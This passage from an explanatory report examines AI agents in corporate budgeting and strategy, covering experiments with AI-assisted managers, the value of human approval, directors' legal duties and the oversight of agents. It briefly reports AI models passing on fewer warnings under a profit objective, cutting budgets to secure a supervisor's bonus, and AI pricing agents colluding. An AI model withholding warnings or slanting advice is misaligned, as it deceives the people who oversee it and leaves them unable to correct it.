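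Kanis and colleagues instructed the chatbot to list pros and cons using only information from the videos, so participants got more material but no independent evidence. The models in the Kickstarter tournament, by contrast, compared projects and chose between them. A chatbot that lists ten considerations leaves the manager to decide which ones matter, and that may be the harder part of the job.

People who used AI also reported more information overload, and felt more time pressure even when they had no time limit. Their sense of ownership of their lists fell from an average score of 5.6 to 5.0 without a time limit, and from 5.2 to 4.5 with one. They also remembered less. Under time pressure, people with AI later recalled an average of 1.44 of the points they had written themselves, compared with 1.99 for people without AI, and even fewer of the AI's points.

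The study measured ownership of the lists, not of the final choice, so it doesn't show that people felt less responsible for what they decided. The loss of memory still matters for approval, because a manager who approves an investment in March may have to defend it to the board in November. She will find that harder if she can't remember the reasons or never thought of them as hers.

### Who evaluates and who delegates

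*Beyond Black Boxes* tested whether a more specialised system would make people think harder. In December 2024, 976 managers wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated its chance of success and then revised the plan. About a third worked alone, others used ordinary GPT-4o, and the rest used a version of Aristotle, the system of agents for developing business theories, that also ran on GPT-4o but had three agents instead of ten. Two human experts rated every plan before and after revision without knowing which kind of help its author had received.

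Ordinary GPT-4o improved the plans by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, compared with working alone. Aristotle produced no average improvement, yet its users raised their own estimates of success by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4o users. A board that judged the plans by how much their writers' confidence had grown would therefore have picked the less useful system.

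Results differed between groups of managers. Among the 184 with at least ten years' managerial experience, Aristotle improved the plans by 0.42 points. These managers also sent more messages asking the system to evaluate or refine something. Among the 113 people with PhDs, Aristotle raised estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points but did not detectably improve the plans. Of the PhD holders who used Aristotle, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o, so many Aristotle users in this group seem to have accepted its first answer.

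The experienced managers' confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, more than the average for all Aristotle users, although the paper describes their gains as coming without inflated confidence. Some of that added confidence was probably justified, since their plans improved too. The groups are also small, with roughly 60 experienced managers and 40 PhD holders in each of the three conditions. The pattern needs another test before a company uses it to choose reviewers.

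Csaszar and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that an AI system's design determines whether users evaluate its output critically or delegate to it passively. Design probably matters, but experienced managers and PhD holders used the same system differently. A company can't assume that everyone will use a tool as a copilot because it is labelled one, or that its best-educated staff will be the most careful.

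### Automation bias and persuasion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, managers' scores for this tendency rose by 0.37 on a seven-point scale after they used GPT-4o and by 0.18 after they used Aristotle, compared with managers who worked alone. The scores come from a questionnaire, so they measure managers' reported attitudes, not how often managers accepted a wrong answer. Managers with higher scores at the start also improved their plans slightly more. This can happen because accepting mostly good suggestions unchecked works well until a bad one arrives, and the food waste exercise included no deliberate mistakes.

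People can be swayed by an agent's false recommendations even when they decide as a group. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Foster and Coovert in which a simulated agent's recommendations significantly influenced student groups' decisions, whether or not the recommendations were true.

Zheng and colleagues gave an AI an equal vote in a study with 20 English teachers in China. Each committee had two teachers and the AI, and its task was to rank three student essays. The members read the essays alone, presented their rankings, discussed them for 15 minutes and then decided by majority vote. A machine-learning model scored the essays for the AI, and a hidden person controlled when it spoke, within fixed rules.

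The teachers valued the AI's contribution and thought it made the result more objective, but it stayed a secondary member because it couldn't follow the discussion or respond to new arguments. Its vote gave it formal authority but little real authority, the opposite of an agent whose recommendations are always approved. Current language models can follow a discussion far better, so an AI that joins a board today may have more influence than this one had in 2023. In an early trial, people said the AI sounded like an answer key because it went straight to its conclusions. The researchers then made it sound uncertain when its model had low confidence. The weight a committee gives an AI can therefore depend on wording that its members don't control.

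AI can also be very persuasive when that is its task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A finance chief reading a budget proposal is in a different position from someone asked to donate. But if an agent can make a strong case for almost anything, the strength of its case is weak evidence that the proposal is good.

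### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals. Ten are bad and would each lose $1 million, and the other 90 are good and would each earn $0.3 million. If the company approves everything, it earns $27 million on the good proposals and loses $10 million on the bad ones, for a net gain of $17 million. A reviewer raises that total by $1 million for each bad proposal they stop and lowers it by $0.3 million for each good one they stop.

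| Reviewer | Saved on bad proposals | Lost on good proposals | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 30% of the bad and 5% of the good | $3 million | $1.35 million | +$1.65 million |
| Rejects 10% of the bad and 5% of the good | $1 million | $1.35 million | −$0.35 million |
| Approves everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The reviewer who catches 10% of the bad proposals is worse than one who signs without reading. The board would struggle to distinguish that reviewer from the one who adds $1.65 million from their rejection rates alone, because they reject an average of 5.5 and 7.5 proposals out of 100, respectively. Rejection rates don't show whether a reviewer rejected the right proposals.

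Review adds value only if the reviewer is sufficiently more likely to reject a bad proposal than a good one. If the reviewer rejects a share c of the bad proposals and a share r of the good ones, c/r must exceed the total value of the good proposals divided by the total loss from the bad ones. Here that threshold is 27/10, so the reviewer must be more than 2.7 times as likely to reject a bad proposal as a good one.

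This threshold rises as the agent gets better. If only two of the 100 proposals are bad, it is 14.7, and the reviewer who used to add $1.65 million now costs the company $0.87 million. The reviewer is just as skilled, but has fewer bad proposals to catch and more good ones to reject by mistake. Larger losses lower the threshold. If ten proposals are bad and each would lose $10 million, even the reviewer who catches one in ten adds $8.65 million. A company can therefore have good reason to stop reviewing small transfers but keep a mediocre reviewer for acquisitions.

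Reviewers can also let bad proposals through because rejecting them would be unpleasant. In a model by Neshenko and Ryall, which the journal editor Todd Zenger summarises in *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), AI-driven strategies settle into silent collusion and companies stop renewing themselves. The humans in charge still have the authority to restart innovation, but they may rationally choose to enjoy the comfortable profits instead.

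### The case for leaving the agent alone

When a model predicts better than the reviewer, overriding it will often make the results worse. In the Kickstarter tournament, the average of the best expert's and the best model's rankings was less accurate than the model's ranking alone. People also override models for poor reasons. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing even minor errors and went back to worse human judgment. On this view, the finance chief who has never refused one of 200 transfers may be doing her job well.

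In the same research, people were much more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output slightly, which is a reason to keep them involved even if they don't catch errors. A sales manager who can change a forecast by 5% may make it a little worse, but the company is still better off if she would otherwise have rejected it.

A company deciding whether to keep a human approval step needs to compare AI plus a person with AI alone. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) compared people who had advanced AI with people who had less help, so it doesn't show whether a person's approval adds anything. The study gave 991 people, who were not a sample of executives, six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no numerical forecasts. One of the advanced assistants helped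 even though the researchers had designed it to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events usually happen. One question had an outsized effect on the results. Without it, the overconfident assistant improved accuracy by 29% and the other by 41%.

Research on retail forecasting suggests that the answer varies by task. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews one study in which AI did especially well with frequent data, while human judgment remained essential for rare or unexpected events. It also describes a field experiment in which human involvement improved accuracy in stable conditions with long horizons. These findings are not easy to reconcile, and neither gives a company a simple rule for when to override the AI.

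More accurate forecasts may not give the company the result it wants. The same review describes a bakery business where AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered sales, possibly because the shops baked less and sold out earlier. A manager who ordered extra bread would have seemed to be overriding a good forecast, but she might have been right if an unsold loaf costs less than a lost customer. The argument against overrides is therefore strongest when the company can measure the result it cares about and the model predicts that result.

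### Someone to answer for it

Companies also use approval to make an identifiable person responsible, which can justify keeping a reviewer who loses money. If the weaker reviewer in the example costs $0.35 million for every 100 proposals, owners might still think it worth paying for somebody who must explain each decision and bear the consequences, just as they pay for audits that usually find nothing.

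Requiring human approval serves its purpose only if the person approving has some control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what can happen otherwise in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

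Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. They received much of the blame, although they had acted on what the control panel showed.

A finance chief who approves an agent's transfers can be in much the same position. Suppose she has two minutes to review each one and sees only the agent's summary, which omits the signed television contract that makes a transfer impossible to reverse. When the money is lost, the log shows her name and the time she clicked. The supplier can say its agent only made a recommendation, and the chief executive can say a qualified person approved it. Blaming her may satisfy the owners, but it gives nobody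 a reason to fix the summary.

A manager can also use the agent to escape blame. If she had a week to review the recommendation and her own figures to check it against, "the model recommended it" is a poor excuse, and Elish's argument doesn't apply. The company can't tell from a signature whether a manager is a scapegoat or is using the agent as an excuse. It has to find out what she could have known at the time and whether she could have refused without being punished for the delay.

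For the finance chief with two minutes to review the transfer, the answer to both questions is probably no. The people who set the pace at 200 transfers a month and decided what the summary would include had more control over the loss, but their names are not on the transfer.

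## Who is legally answerable when a company acts on an AI's advice?

When a company acts on an AI's advice, the company is liable to outsiders for what it does, and its directors and officers answer to the company for how they made the decision. Nobody can sue the software, because it isn't a legal person, and the supplier's contract usually limits what a customer can claim. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors who inform themselves and act honestly are seldom personally liable for a bad decision. A serious mistake can therefore leave shareholders and workers with the whole loss. No court appears to have decided yet whether directors breached their duties by relying on an AI.

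### Why an AI can't hold the office

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let the board delegate, and every schedule of delegated authority depends on them. Section 141(b) requires each director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. A similar rule in Kazakhstan puts SKAI's seat in doubt. An AI also can't sit on the committees that exercise the board's powers, because only directors can. A company's charter may transfer the board's powers to someone else, but only to a "person or persons".

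A company can let an AI agent move money within set limits and remain under its board's direction, if the board or its officers set those limits and can withdraw them. A board that let an agent change how all the company's capital was allocated, and never examined the results, would struggle to show that it was still directing the business.

British law is slightly looser. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person but lets other companies fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but it had still not come into force ten years later. Software can't fill those seats because it isn't a company. British law also imposes duties on "shadow directors", people whose instructions the board is accustomed to follow. An AI isn't a person, but one whose every recommendation the board accepted would otherwise fit that description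 quite well.

### How Delaware judges a decision that went wrong

Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes as the care a reasonably prudent person would use in the same position. When shareholders sue, however, Delaware courts apply a more lenient test.

Delaware courts review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, which the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would benefit the company. If the presumption holds, the court doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. Shareholders can defeat the presumption by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith, or were grossly negligent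 in informing themselves.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in agreeing to sell the company, even though they were experienced and the price of $55 a share was well above the market price. They had agreed to the sale after a two-hour meeting at which the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, spoke for 20 minutes. They had no valuation of the company and hadn't read the merger agreement.

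Trans Union's finance chief had worked out whether a buyer could repay its loans if it paid $50 or $60 a share. He hadn't worked out what the company was worth, and the directors didn't ask how Van Gorkom had arrived at his price of $55. An agent's figures can mislead a board in the same way. If a manager asks an agent which of two plants would be cheaper to close, the answer may be detailed and correct, but it won't show whether either plant should be closed.

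Delaware's legislature responded to the case with Section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter remove directors' liability to pay damages for breaching the duty of care. According to Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith*, many companies have adopted such a clause, which has made good faith much more important in lawsuits because the clause can't protect directors who act in bad faith.

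Since 2022, a company's charter has also been able to protect senior officers, but not against claims brought by the company or by shareholders on its behalf. If a finance chief carelessly recommends an AI agent's plan and the directors carelessly approve it, the finance chief could therefore owe damages even if the directors do not.

### Can software be an expert?

Under Section 141(e), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expert competence, and if the company chose the person with reasonable care. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that Delaware doesn't require directors to investigate an expert's report independently.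 But the court in *Van Gorkom* held that the section protects "good faith, not blind reliance".

The word "person" is the obvious obstacle to directors relying on an AI directly. A board can probably avoid this problem by having the finance chief present the agent's forecast as part of her own report, so that the directors rely on her. She would need to understand the forecast well enough for them to believe she was competent to present it. A consultancy that used AI to prepare a report and put its own name to it could also qualify. A supplier that only licenses a model is less likely to qualify, because it presents nothing to the board and may say in its terms that the output is not professional advice.

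Directors might argue instead that a forecast saved in the planning system is one of the company's "records". A court could easily reply that records describe past events, not an agent's predictions.

There is a reasonable case for extending section 141(e) to software. Directors can't investigate everything themselves, which is why the section exists, and a well-tested model may forecast better than a paid expert. A company could show reasonable care in selecting the model by testing it on past decisions of the same kind. But the risk of losing a professional reputation or facing a negligence claim gives a human expert a reason to be careful, and that risk doesn't apply to a model. Directors can also manage without the extension, because they would lose one defence but still have the business judgment rule.

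Relying on human experts doesn't fully protect directors either. In *Reliance by Directors*, Atkins (2014) argued that courts were applying the section in a way that gave directors too little protection. Atkins was responding to a case about the sale of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company. The bank advising the board also hoped to earn fees by lending to the buyer, and the court faulted the directors for overseeing the bank poorly. A board that asks an agent whether to buy more AI services would have a similar reason to ask what the agent's supplier sells.

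### The duty to monitor

Directors must also monitor the company after they make a decision. Under *Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), they breach the duty of loyalty if they make no effort to set up a reporting system for serious legal risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Both count as bad faith, so the company's charter can't remove the liability.

Shareholders rarely win these cases, but they have had some success since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case against the directors proceed. In 2021 a lower court allowed a similar claim about aircraft safety at Boeing. In 2023 the same court held, in a case about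 McDonald's, that officers also have a duty of oversight.

An agent that decides which warnings to pass on is part of the company's reporting system, and in So's experiment a profit objective made models pass on fewer warnings. A board that honestly believed such a system worked would probably not be liable, because shareholders have to show bad faith. Directors who knew the agent was dropping safety warnings and did nothing about it would face a much greater risk of liability.

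The duty mainly concerns illegal conduct rather than financial losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, shareholders of Citigroup sued its directors for missing the signs of a collapse in the mortgage market. The court dismissed those claims because they rested on the directors' misjudgment of a business risk. A claim over a wrong sales forecast would probably fail for the same reason, but a claim over a pricing agent that made unlawful agreements with competitors might not.

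### Britain and Australia ask more of directors

Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They can follow advice, but they have to make the decision themselves. The section allows their discretion to be restricted by the company's constitution or by an agreement the company has properly entered into. A rule like the one that gave Vital its veto might therefore be lawful in the UK, but an unwritten habit of approving whatever an agent recommends would not be covered by this exception.

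Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. The minimum is what could reasonably be expected of someone doing that director's job, but a director with greater knowledge must meet a higher standard. A machine-learning specialist on the board should therefore notice problems with a forecast that other directors might reasonably miss.

British directors can delegate work, but they have to understand and supervise it. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after one trader in Singapore lost more than £800 million in unauthorised trades. He had been reporting large profits from trading that was supposed to carry little risk, and his superiors didn't find out how that was possible. A court later disqualified several of them from being directors. If an AI agent reports excellent results and nobody in the company can explain how it got them, the board should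 worry for the same reason.

The Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011), usually called the Centro case, is the clearest judgment on what directors must read for themselves. The directors of a shopping-centre group had approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They said that the papers were long and complicated, and that they had relied on management and the auditors. The judge held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves. These directors could have seen the mistake without being accountants, because they already knew that large debts were due within the year. The judge also rejected their argument that they had received too much information, because a board controls what it receives.

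After the Centro ruling, an Australian director who read only an AI summary of the annual accounts would have a poor defence if the summary left out a debt the director knew about. The ruling concerned accounts, which directors have a specific legal duty to approve, so it doesn't establish that they must read every market study in full.

| | Delaware | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
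| Test for carelessness | Gross negligence | Reasonable care, with a higher standard for directors who know more | Reasonable care, with a defence for informed business judgments |
| Relying on others | Full protection if in good faith, and if the company chose outside experts with care | Permitted, but directors must supervise and make the decision | Presumed reasonable if in good faith and after an independent assessment |
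| Can the company waive damages in advance? | Yes, for directors | No, though a court can excuse an honest and reasonable director | No, though a court can excuse an honest director |

In Australia, the corporate regulator can also sue directors, as it did in the Centro case. The judge fined Centro's chief executive A$30,000 and banned its finance chief from managing companies for two years, but did not fine or ban the non-executive directors.

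### A plant closure that proves to be a mistake

Suppose an AI agent advises a manufacturer to close a plant that makes garden hoses. It forecasts that falling demand would make the plant lose $3 million a year for the next five years, or $15 million in total. Closing the plant would cost $8 million, so closure appears to save $7 million. The board approves. Demand then recovers enough that the plant would have earned $2 million a year. The company has spent $8 million on the closure and missed out on $10 million in earnings, so it is $18 million worse off than if it had kept the plant open.

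A Delaware court would start with conflicts of interest rather than the $18 million, checking, for example, whether the chief executive's bonus depended on cutting costs that year. It would then examine what the directors knew when they voted. The minutes and papers would show how long they had to read the proposal, who explained it and what they asked. It would help the directors if they had discussed alternatives, such as selling the plant or closing it temporarily.

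The most useful question would have been how likely the forecast was to be right. If those are the only two outcomes, closing the plant gains $7 million when the forecast is right and loses $18 million when it is wrong, so the closure is worth approving only if the chance of the forecast being right is above 18/25, or 72%. Directors who asked for the agent's record on similar forecasts, and learned that it had been right about 80% of the time, made a sensible decision that turned out badly, as about one in five such decisions will.

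Now suppose the directors first saw a two-page summary at the meeting, asked nothing and voted after 20 minutes. That would closely resemble *Van Gorkom*, and a court could find gross negligence. If the charter had a protective clause, the directors would still pay no damages unless the shareholders also showed disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders who sued before the closure might be able to stop it, but they would have to act quickly.

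In Britain no such clause would protect the directors, but the company would have to prove that their carelessness caused the loss. If a careful board would have read the same forecast and still closed the plant, the company might recover nothing. The company itself would also have to sue, and because a board seldom sues its own members, that often means waiting for new owners or a liquidator.

The workers who lost their jobs would be even less likely to win a claim against the directors. British directors must consider employees' interests when they decide what will make the company succeed, but they owe that duty to the company rather than to employees. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares company law in several countries, finds that employees have exceptionally few ways to enforce it. It also says that replacing an employee with AI isn't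 in itself unfair dismissal if the employer selects people for redundancy fairly, and cites an Irish case about a TikTok worker whose monitoring work was being transferred to an AI tool. The workers' main protection is employment law, such as the rules on notice and consultation before mass redundancies.

### A chief executive who followed ChatGPT

The closest judgment so far concerns a breach of contract rather than directors' duties. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more, paying $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million. The contract left the studio's founders and chief executive in control of its operations and let Krafton dismiss them only for specified reasons. By May 2025, Krafton expected to owe $191.8 million of the additional payment.

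Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". A colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders probably wouldn't cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit. He then consulted ChatGPT. Its first answer was also that the payment would be difficult to cancel, but it later produced a plan in case the two sides couldn't agree, which included taking control of the studio's publishing accounts. Krafton followed most of the plan and dismissed the three leaders.

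Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. The judge reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period in which the studio's revenue could trigger the payment, but left any damages to be decided later. Will treated the ChatGPT plan as Krafton's own conduct and used it, along with Kim's messages, to reconstruct what the company did. The judge rejected the reasons Krafton later gave for the dismissals as pretexts.

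Kim admitted deleting some relevant ChatGPT logs. Conversations with a lawyer are usually confidential, but Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's conversations with a chatbot may not be, and that the other side in a lawsuit may obtain the prompts as evidence. In the plant closure case, shareholders' lawyers would want to know whether the manager asked the agent if the plant should close or asked it to argue for closing it.

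A company can't escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

### Could directors be liable for ignoring good advice?

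In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most tugs at the time had no owner-supplied radio, but the court decided that an entire industry could be careless. If AI forecasts become cheap and reliably better than managers' own, a court might similarly find that a careful board would have obtained one.

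Such a claim is unlikely to succeed soon under Delaware law, because shareholders would have to prove gross negligence, whereas the tug owners faced an ordinary negligence test. Directors who read the agent's forecast and rejected it for a recorded reason would almost certainly be safe, even if that reason was wrong. Directors who never looked at a forecast they had paid for would have a weaker defense. British and Australian directors face a greater risk of liability because the standard of reasonable care can rise as ordinary practice changes.

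Shareholders would also need to show that the advice was good when the agent gave it, not only that it later proved right. That requires a record of the agent's forecasts on similar decisions, which few companies have for something as rare as closing a plant.

Warnings about illegal conduct are a greater risk. If an agent tells the board that a plant is falsifying its safety tests and the directors do nothing, shareholders could bring a *Caremark* claim and use the log to show when the warning was given. The source of the warning would matter less than whether the directors knew about it. If the agent raises 400 alerts a month and nearly all are false, it would be harder to show that the directors deliberately ignored the true one.

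### Where regulation reaches the decision

The EU's AI Act applies to some budget decisions through its rules on employment. Mirishli (2025), in *The Role of Legal Frameworks in Shaping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Use*, lists employment among the Act's high-risk uses, which require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's list includes systems intended for decisions about people's terms of work, promotion or dismissal. Employers that use such a system must tell the affected workers about it and assign people with the necessary competence and authority to oversee it.

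An agent that ranks the employees at a plant and recommends whom to dismiss is therefore probably high-risk. An agent that only compares the costs of two plants may not be, even if its advice leads to 300 redundancies. The boundary is uncertain because closing a plant also ends people's contracts, but the Act focuses on systems that assess people. A company could stay outside these rules by using an agent only to choose the plant and having a person decide which employees to dismiss.

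The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers then moved to postpone the duties for employment uses until 2 December 2027. A company that plans to use such a system in 2027 should confirm which date is in force.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision, such as dismissal, that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the rule may apply when a manager signs an agent's redundancy list without checking it.

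Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than EU law does, but gives people a right to contest them. It treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. In California, new rules will apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgment in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. These laws all protect individuals whose data a company processes, so they are poorly suited to a decision about a whole plant.

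American securities law instead regulates the accounts. A listed company needs internal controls that give reasonable assurance that it carries out transactions as management has authorised and records them correctly. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management assesses the controls over financial reporting every year, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the company's reports. An agent that can make payments therefore needs documented limits and a log that auditors can test.

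Closing the hose plant would also affect the accounts directly, because the company would have to reduce the plant's recorded value and recognise the cost of redundancies. If it used the agent's forecast to estimate those figures, its controls should cover the forecast. Those controls help to make the accounts reliable, but they don't test whether closing the plant is a good decision. Other decisions, such as moving an advertising budget from one unit to another, may not change the published accounts at all.

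Banks have the most relevant rules because they have used forecasting models for decades. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance that asked banks to keep a list of their models, have independent staff test them, and make sure that people with enough skill and influence could challenge the results. The Bank of England has applied similar principles to larger banks since 2024.

It is less clear how far these rules apply to an agent that gives strategic advice. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. An agent's forecast of loan losses fits that definition, but its recommendation to leave the mortgage market might not. The British principles also cover qualitative outputs, so they would be easier to apply to such advice.

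None of these rules would stop an ordinary manufacturer from closing a plant on the basis of an untested forecast, as long as it dismissed people fairly and kept accurate accounts. Company law mostly governs decisions to buy a competitor, enter a country or end a research programme, and courts applying it seldom examine the decision itself.

### What the supplier owes

A company that loses money on an agent's advice can try to recover it from the supplier, but the contract often prevents this. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's total liability to the previous year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the manufacturer paid $300,000 a year for its agent, that limit would cover less than 2% of the $18 million. The company might recover even less, because much of the $18 million is lost profit.

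Suppliers have a fair argument for these limits. They can't see how a customer will use a model, and they would charge far more if they had to insure every strategic decision. The customer chose the data, the prompt and the objective, and made the final decision. The customer would also have to prove that a fault in the model caused the loss, which is difficult because a good forecast can still be wrong.

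Customers have a stronger claim if the supplier lied. A supplier that advertised an accuracy rate it knew to be false could be liable for misrepresentation, and contracts generally can't exclude liability for fraud. British courts can also strike out an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, though they are reluctant to do so when the customer is a large company that could have negotiated.

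A large customer may get more from negotiating other terms than from asking for an unlimited guarantee. It could require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, keep logs for several years and help explain an output in a lawsuit. Those terms would help directors show what they had relied on, even if the customer recovered no money.

A contract between a company and its AI supplier doesn't bind outsiders. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that a software supplier's tools had discriminated against him when employers used them to screen applicants. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent, without deciding whether it was liable. A supplier whose system chose which workers to dismiss might face a similar claim.

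The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover a company's lost profits. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI.

### Bills that would move liability to developers

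Several American bills would make AI developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, but none has become law. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives. It would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The published outline includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

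The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help a competitor if a budget agent broke into the competitor's computers to look for prices. It would probably not help the manufacturer that closed its plant. The manufacturer is the developer's customer rather than a third party, and the agent only gave advice, which the board chose to follow. The workers who lost their jobs are third parties, but the board intended the closure.

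Other proposals come closer to covering a customer's losses. The US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, which a Democratic senator introduced in September 2025, has a section on developers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. A Republican draft from March 2026 would cover financial harm and make similar contract terms unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

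Some of these bills would also create new liabilities for companies that use AI. The Republican draft would treat a company that substantially modifies a model as its developer, which might include a manufacturer that retrains a model on its own budget data. Under the AI LEAD Act, a company that deploys a model could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach. The AI Agent Accountability Act would make companies liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

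Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans may support them on AI. But President Trump has opposed measures that could slow the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. Until one of these bills passes, a company that wants its supplier to share the cost of bad advice will have to negotiate that before signing the contract.

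## Who should oversee these agents, and how should decision rights be divided?

Courts rarely examine whether a business decision was wise, and AI suppliers rarely cover the losses from a bad one, so a company has to do most of the oversight of its AI agents itself. No single overseer is enough, because the people who understand an agent best usually run it or benefit from it, and the most independent people see little of what it does. A sensible arrangement is for the board to set the limits, the finance chief to run a budget agent within them, and internal audit to test the agent and report to a committee with no executives on it. An agent can make small, reversible budget transfers alone if the company also caps their total. People should make the decisions that are hard to undo, eliminate jobs or take years to evaluate.

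### Eight possible overseers

| Overseer | What it can see | What it lacks | Where it has a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | The whole strategy, and whatever managers send up | Time, and often knowledge of AI | It approved the plan the agent serves |
| Board committee | Controls and auditors' reports in detail | A view of the whole strategy | Executives may sit on it |
| Chief executive | Every unit, including staff and customers | Time for detail | Pay often depends on this year's results |
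| Finance chief | The ledger, the budget and the agent's settings | Distance from the agent | May have chosen the agent and promised savings |
| Risk function | Limits and incidents across the company | Power to stop a profitable agent | Executives set its budget and pay |
| Internal audit | Any log or record, after the event | A say before money moves, and sometimes technical skill | It can't fairly test controls it designed |
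| Outside auditor | The accounts and the controls behind them | A duty to judge whether decisions are wise | The company pays its fee |
| Investors | Published results and disclosures | Logs, prompts and rejected options | Some prefer a quick profit |

The finance chief is the obvious person to run a budget agent, because she knows the ledger and already answers for the budget. But if she told the board that the agent would save money, evidence that it made poor transfers also reflects badly on her, so someone else has to check its work. The chief executive has a wider view but is often a worse judge of whether the agent's advice is neutral. In So and Imas's experiment, models cut budgets further when the cut would secure their own supervisor's bonus.

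The risk function, the staff who track what could go wrong across a company, can check every day whether an agent is staying within its limits. It can also notice when agents work against each other. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds while a revenue protection agent blocks them. But the risk function often lacks the rank to stop an executive from overruling its warning about an agent that seems to be making money.

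Internal auditors are employees who test whether a company's controls work. They can trace a sample of transfers through the logs to check whether the agent stayed within its limits. Outside auditors may run similar tests, but mainly to check whether the accounts are accurate, and accounts can be accurate even when they record a bad transfer.

Investors depend on what the company publishes. Henderson and Smith (2026) report in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* that investors increasingly use AI tools to compare companies' disclosures. Those tools can't read logs that haven't been published. Shareholder votes also put little pressure on directors. In the 2026 proxy season, directors of S&P 500 companies won 96% support on average, and the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees won 97%.

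### Full board or committee?

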